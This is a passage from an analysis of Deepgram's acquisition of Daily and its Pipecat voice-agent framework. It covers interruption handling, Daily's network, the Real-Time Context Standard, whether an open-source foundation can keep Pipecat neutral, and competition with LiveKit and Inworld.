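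Deepgram linked the January funding to OfOne by name, but no source links that money to the purchase of Daily. Deepgram also had revenue to draw on.

Tiger Global had invested in both companies. Y Combinator probably owned part of both too, since each went through its programme in 2016. A high price for Daily would benefit a shared investor through its Daily stake and hurt it through its Deepgram stake, so its interest depends on which stake is larger, and those sizes are not public. The two companies already knew each other, because Deepgram has supplied the transcription in Daily's products since 2019.

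The sale may not have closed yet. In October, Deepgram wrote that it "is acquiring" Daily and that Daily's team would join afterwards. Sacra still called the acquisition "planned" in late November, though its profile may have been out of date. Neither company appears to have announced by early December that the sale had closed. Kwindla Hultman Kramer, a co-founder of Daily, will become Deepgram's head of open source. Kramer wrote that Deepgram will keep selling and developing all of Daily's current products.

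### What Pipecat does

Pipecat moves audio and text between the models in a voice agent in units called frames, which its documentation compares to packages on a conveyor belt. The speech-to-text stage takes in audio frames and produces text frames, and the later stages pass frames on in the same way. Each stage only has to handle the frames it needs, so a developer can switch speech-to-text suppliers without changing the other stages.

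Pipecat also handles interruptions, which are harder. Suppose a hospital's agent is reading out Doctor Lee's free times when the patient says, "Tuesday's fine." Ordinary frames wait in a queue, but the interruption signal skips it. According to Pipecat's documentation, the language model then stops generating text, text-to-speech drops the words it hasn't spoken, and the last stage discards any audio it hasn't played. Pipecat keeps the results of function calls, so the agent still gets the calendar data if it arrives at that moment. As with Deepgram's own method, the conversation history includes only the agent's words that were spoken before the interruption.

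Sometimes the interruption is only a cough, so the agent stops talking but has no new words to answer. Pipecat then runs the language model once so that the agent either asks the patient to repeat what they said or continues from where it stopped.

A developer can write all this without Pipecat, but it takes work. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, built a cascaded system and tried it on a small robot. The team wrote that barge-in, when a user interrupts the system, "is where most voice demos fall apart", and handling a single interruption required five components to act together.

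### What the network does

Deepgram's speech services normally receive live audio over a WebSocket, a type of connection that delivers every piece of data in order. If a weak mobile signal loses one piece, everything behind it has to wait until it arrives. Daily's network uses WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video that can skip a lost piece and continue. This suits conversation better because a 20-millisecond gap in speech is barely audible, while a half-second pause is awkward.

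The network has 75 points of presence, sites where a call can enter or leave it. A nearby site shortens the first part of the journey, over the public internet, where delays are least predictable. But Deepgram runs its speech models in only a few regions, so a caller far from all of them still waits for the audio to travel.

Daily also sells video tools with recording and live streaming, as Kramer's talk *The New Primitives* (2026) explains. Its hosting service, Pipecat Cloud, replaced Daily Bots, an earlier service that could not run a customer's own Python code, according to BlogGeek.me's *The future of Video APIs is… AI*. Customers can move an agent from Pipecat Cloud to their own machines.

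### One call, before and after

Before the purchase, a hospital that used Deepgram's Voice Agent API to let patients move appointments by phone, for example, still needed a phone company to take the calls. It also needed somewhere to run its own program, which forwarded the audio to Deepgram and looked up the calendar.

| Part of the call | Supplier before | Supplier with Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or browser connection | Another company, such as Twilio | Daily |
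| Running the hospital's program | The hospital or a cloud company | Pipecat Cloud |
| Transcription and turn detection | Deepgram | Deepgram |
| Writing the reply | Another company's language model | The same, with Daily's PhoneLLM in testing |
| Speaking the reply | Deepgram | Deepgram |
| Linking the stages | Deepgram's Voice Agent API | The Voice Agent API or Pipecat |

The hospital could already have combined these parts, because Daily and Deepgram were partners. Deepgram's partnership page describes how to turn on live transcription in Daily's products with one setting. So the purchase gives customers few new abilities. Its main benefit to them is that one supplier has to fix the problem when a call fails, wherever the fault lies.

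Buying Daily gives Deepgram a larger share of what developers spend on voice agents. LiveKit's comparison of its own framework with Pipecat includes sample code for a Pipecat agent in which Daily carries the sound, Deepgram transcribes it, an OpenAI model writes the reply and Cartesia speaks it. Without Daily, Deepgram would have earned money only from that agent's transcription. Once it owns Daily, it also earns money from the connection, even if the developer never buys a Deepgram voice.

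Daily's phone service is an awkward addition, though, because two Deepgram customers, Telnyx and Twilio, offer phone services too. Pipecat's examples for phone agents list all three, and Twilio is also a Deepgram shareholder.

Deepgram plans to make Pipecat the core of a new Voice Agent Platform, which it advertises as the "first complete, open, production-grade platform" for voice AI. That claim is doubtful because LiveKit already sells a network, hosting and other companies' speech models together with an open framework.

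### The Real-Time Context Standard

Deepgram developed the Real-Time Context Standard with the Pipecat team to keep the details that a cascade loses when it converts speech to text.

If a patient on a train whispers, "Can you tell me my test results?", the transcript is the same as if the patient had spoken normally. The language model writes an ordinary reply, the voice reads it at normal volume, and the next passenger may hear the results. The transcript also leaves out any second speaker or crying child, and doesn't mark words the speech model was unsure of.

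The standard adds three kinds of metadata, or information about the words. The right-hand column shows what each might contain for this call.

| Kind of metadata | Who uses it | For the whispering patient |
|---|---|---|
| Context from the audio | The language model | The caller is whispering, and one word was unclear |
| Instructions for using that context | The language model | If the caller whispers, keep private details out of the reply |
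| Guidance on how the reply should sound | Text-to-speech | Speak quietly |

Suppliers' models take such information in different forms, so small programs called adapters translate it for each model. With all three kinds in place, the agent could ask in a low voice whether the patient would prefer a text message.

The standard gives this information a common format, but a speech-to-text model first has to detect the whisper, which is a different task from recognizing the whispered words. Deepgram's *Self-hosted changelog* (2026) lists no feature for the standard between 20 October and 23 November. Pipecat has moved faster on speech output. Version 1.16.0, from 12 November, includes an example in which the language model writes tags in the standard's format for emotions and for sounds such as laughter, and the voice performs them.

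### How it compares with speech-to-speech

A speech-to-speech model doesn't need a label for a whisper, and it can pick up things nobody thought to label, such as a slight hesitation before "yes" that suggests the patient hasn't understood. The standard can convey only what its categories cover and the speech-to-text model detects. Even a good label is less precise than the sound, since "upset" could describe anything from mild annoyance to panic.

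Labels do have the advantage that people can read them. If the agent whispers to a caller who spoke normally, a developer can check whether speech-to-text sent the wrong label or the language model misused a correct one. The developer can also write a firm rule, such as that a whisper never changes what the agent says about medicines. This control is one reason to prefer separate models, and many companies with live agents do prefer them, according to TWIML AI's *Building Voice AI Agents That Don't Suck with Kwindla Kramer* (2025).

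Stephenson told Mehta (2026), in *Why Deepgram’s acquisition of Pipecat maker is a big deal*, that developers felt they had to choose between control and expressive speech, and that with the standard "you actually can have both". That is plausible for a few common signals, but Deepgram doesn't appear to have published a test. A fair test would play the same whispered, angry and noisy calls to a cascade with the standard, the same cascade without it, and a speech-to-speech model. Listeners would then rate the replies.

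In February 2025, Deepgram promised that its text-free model would preserve "nuances, intonation, and emotional tone". The standard is meant to preserve the same qualities while keeping the text, which also protects the market for Deepgram's separate models.

### Who has adopted it

By early December, the only clear adopter besides Deepgram was Pipecat, which helped write the standard. Pipecat's example works with ten text-to-speech suppliers, but they haven't necessarily adopted the standard, because Pipecat can translate the tags into a format that a supplier's voice already accepts.

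LiveKit's *Making voice agents sound human with expressive mode* describes a feature in which the language model writes one set of tags for emotions, pauses and sounds, and LiveKit's software converts them for whichever voice the developer uses. The tags cover how the reply sounds, which is the third kind of metadata in Deepgram's standard. While both formats exist, a developer who moves between the two frameworks may have to change how the agent marks its replies.

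Pipecat already has a standard of its own, RTVI, which reached version 1.0 in June 2025 and covers messages between a user's app and the agent's server. The new standard needs wider support because speech-to-text suppliers have to describe the sound in a common way before the other stages can use it. Most of those suppliers compete with Deepgram and may hesitate to build around a format that Deepgram helped design.

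### Can Pipecat stay neutral?

The same suppliers already depend on Pipecat to reach developers. Pipecat lists 25 speech-to-text options, including Deepgram, AssemblyAI, Cartesia, ElevenLabs and Google. Inworld, which sells artificial voices, advertises its text-to-speech for use with Pipecat. Nvidia's *Which voice agent frameworks integrate with open speech models* (2026) names Pipecat as the main open-source framework for the company's own voice agent design.

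All of them now rely on software whose main developers are joining a competitor. Pipecat has almost 400 contributors, but Kramer credits 18 engineers with building it, and most of them presumably work for Daily. Kramer wrote that "nothing will change" for Daily's customers and the Pipecat community. Deepgram has promised to keep the existing open-source licence, set up an independent Pipecat Foundation, and include its own competitors on the foundation's steering committee.

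The licence is the firmest of these. The two-clause BSD licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided they keep the copyright notice and a disclaimer. Deepgram can't realistically take back the versions that people already have. An independent project called jargo has already rewritten Pipecat in another programming language under the same licence, keeping Daily's copyright notice but without Daily's endorsement. If Deepgram mistreated its rivals, they could copy Pipecat and keep developing it without Deepgram.

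Rivals can easily copy Pipecat's code, but maintaining it is expensive because voice models change every few weeks and Pipecat connects to more than 200 services. The rivals would have to hire engineers, agree on who pays them and persuade developers to switch. Under the licence, Deepgram can also put its best new features only in paid products.

A foundation can deal with some of this if it owns the Pipecat name, controls the official copy of the code and decides who may approve changes. Deepgram alone then couldn't change the licence for future versions or remove a competitor's service. Mark Backman, who helps maintain Pipecat, wrote on the day of the announcement that the foundation had formed and that many of its members compete with Deepgram. Deepgram wrote the same day that the companies "are establishing" it, so some details may still have been undecided.

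The committee will find it harder to prevent favouritism in everyday work. Suppose Cartesia and Deepgram each release a model that needs a change to Pipecat. Deepgram's employees could have their own company's change ready on the first day and review Cartesia's a month later, without breaking any rule. The committee could complain about the delay but couldn't assign work to Deepgram's employees. The best protection for competitors is to pay some of their own engineers to work on Pipecat and insist that the foundation let those engineers approve changes.

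Some companies avoid the problem by giving a project to a foundation that already exists. Six days before Deepgram's announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation added projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*). Such a foundation has several large donors, so it is less likely to depend on one of them. The Pipecat Foundation is new, and its largest supporter will probably be Deepgram, which has promised to invest in Pipecat's development.

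Deepgram has a commercial reason to treat competitors fairly. According to Kramer, one of Daily's partners describes Pipecat as becoming "Linux for real-time AI", after the free operating system that competing companies share. Pipecat can fill that role only if competitors trust it, and developers who lose trust can move to LiveKit. Open hostility to rivals would destroy much of what Deepgram is paying for. Deepgram is more likely to give itself small advantages, such as making its models the default in new projects, which would lose it much less goodwill.

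Deepgram may also need those advantages to profit from the purchase. Sacra points out that people who use the free framework won't necessarily pay for Deepgram's models or infrastructure. If Pipecat is truly neutral, Deepgram's speech-to-text has to win customers there on speed, price and accuracy, and it is now less accurate than the best rivals.

### Is speech-to-text enough on its own?

Hermes Frangoudis was not surprised by the purchase. He runs developer relations at Agora, which also has a network for live audio and video. In a post that Mehta quotes, he argued that "being strictly an STT provider was not viable long term" and pointed to other speech companies that had broadened their range. AssemblyAI, for example, now sells a voice as well, according to its *Pricing built for innovation*. Agora benefits if people believe that speech models need a network around them, but his examples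 are accurate.

Mehta partly disagrees, because Deepgram was no longer only a speech-to-text company. It already sold text-to-speech and will probably release other kinds of model, though Mehta notes that nobody outside the company knows how popular the new voice is. He accepts that making models may not be enough in the long run. In his view, buying Daily lets Deepgram become an infrastructure company, with a large group of developers who quickly report problems with its models. Daily's network can also carry video and other data, so Deepgram could earn money from applications for which it makes no model.

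Deepgram's revenue was growing fast before it owned a network, so "not viable" is too strong for its position in 2026. But its customers can leave easily, and LiveKit has made switching easier still. In August, LiveKit began reselling a speech-to-text model from Speechmatics, a British company, and developers can switch to it in under a minute without a separate access key, according to The Datatech Times' *Speechmatics and LiveKit integrate to close voice agent accuracy gap* (2026). Under this arrangement, LiveKit keeps the customer and the speech-to-text suppliers compete to serve each call.

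LiveKit, which investors valued at $1 billion in January, started with a network and a framework and then added other companies' models, while Deepgram started with models and is buying the network and framework. Deepgram can tune its models and the software around them together, which could reduce delays. LiveKit has less reason to care whose speech-to-text a customer picks, and it can now use that to attract suppliers and developers who worry about Pipecat.

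Four weeks before Deepgram's announcement, Inworld bought Ultravox for an undisclosed sum. Inworld was buying better models, whereas Deepgram bought Daily for the software and network around them. Ultravox, founded in Seattle in 2022 as Fixie, had raised $17 million to build speech models that can handle turn-taking and interruptions, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Seattle voice AI startup Ultravox, formerly known as Fixie, acquired by Inworld*. Inworld already sold a service that combines speech-to-text, a customer's choice of language model and its own voices in one connection, with an advertised delay of under a second.

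Pipecat lists Ultravox as a speech-to-speech service, along with six others from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon. If customers switch from cascades to speech-to-speech models, Inworld will have one to sell. Deepgram would lose sales of transcription and voices, but it could still charge for carrying those customers' calls over Daily's network and running their agents on Pipecat Cloud.
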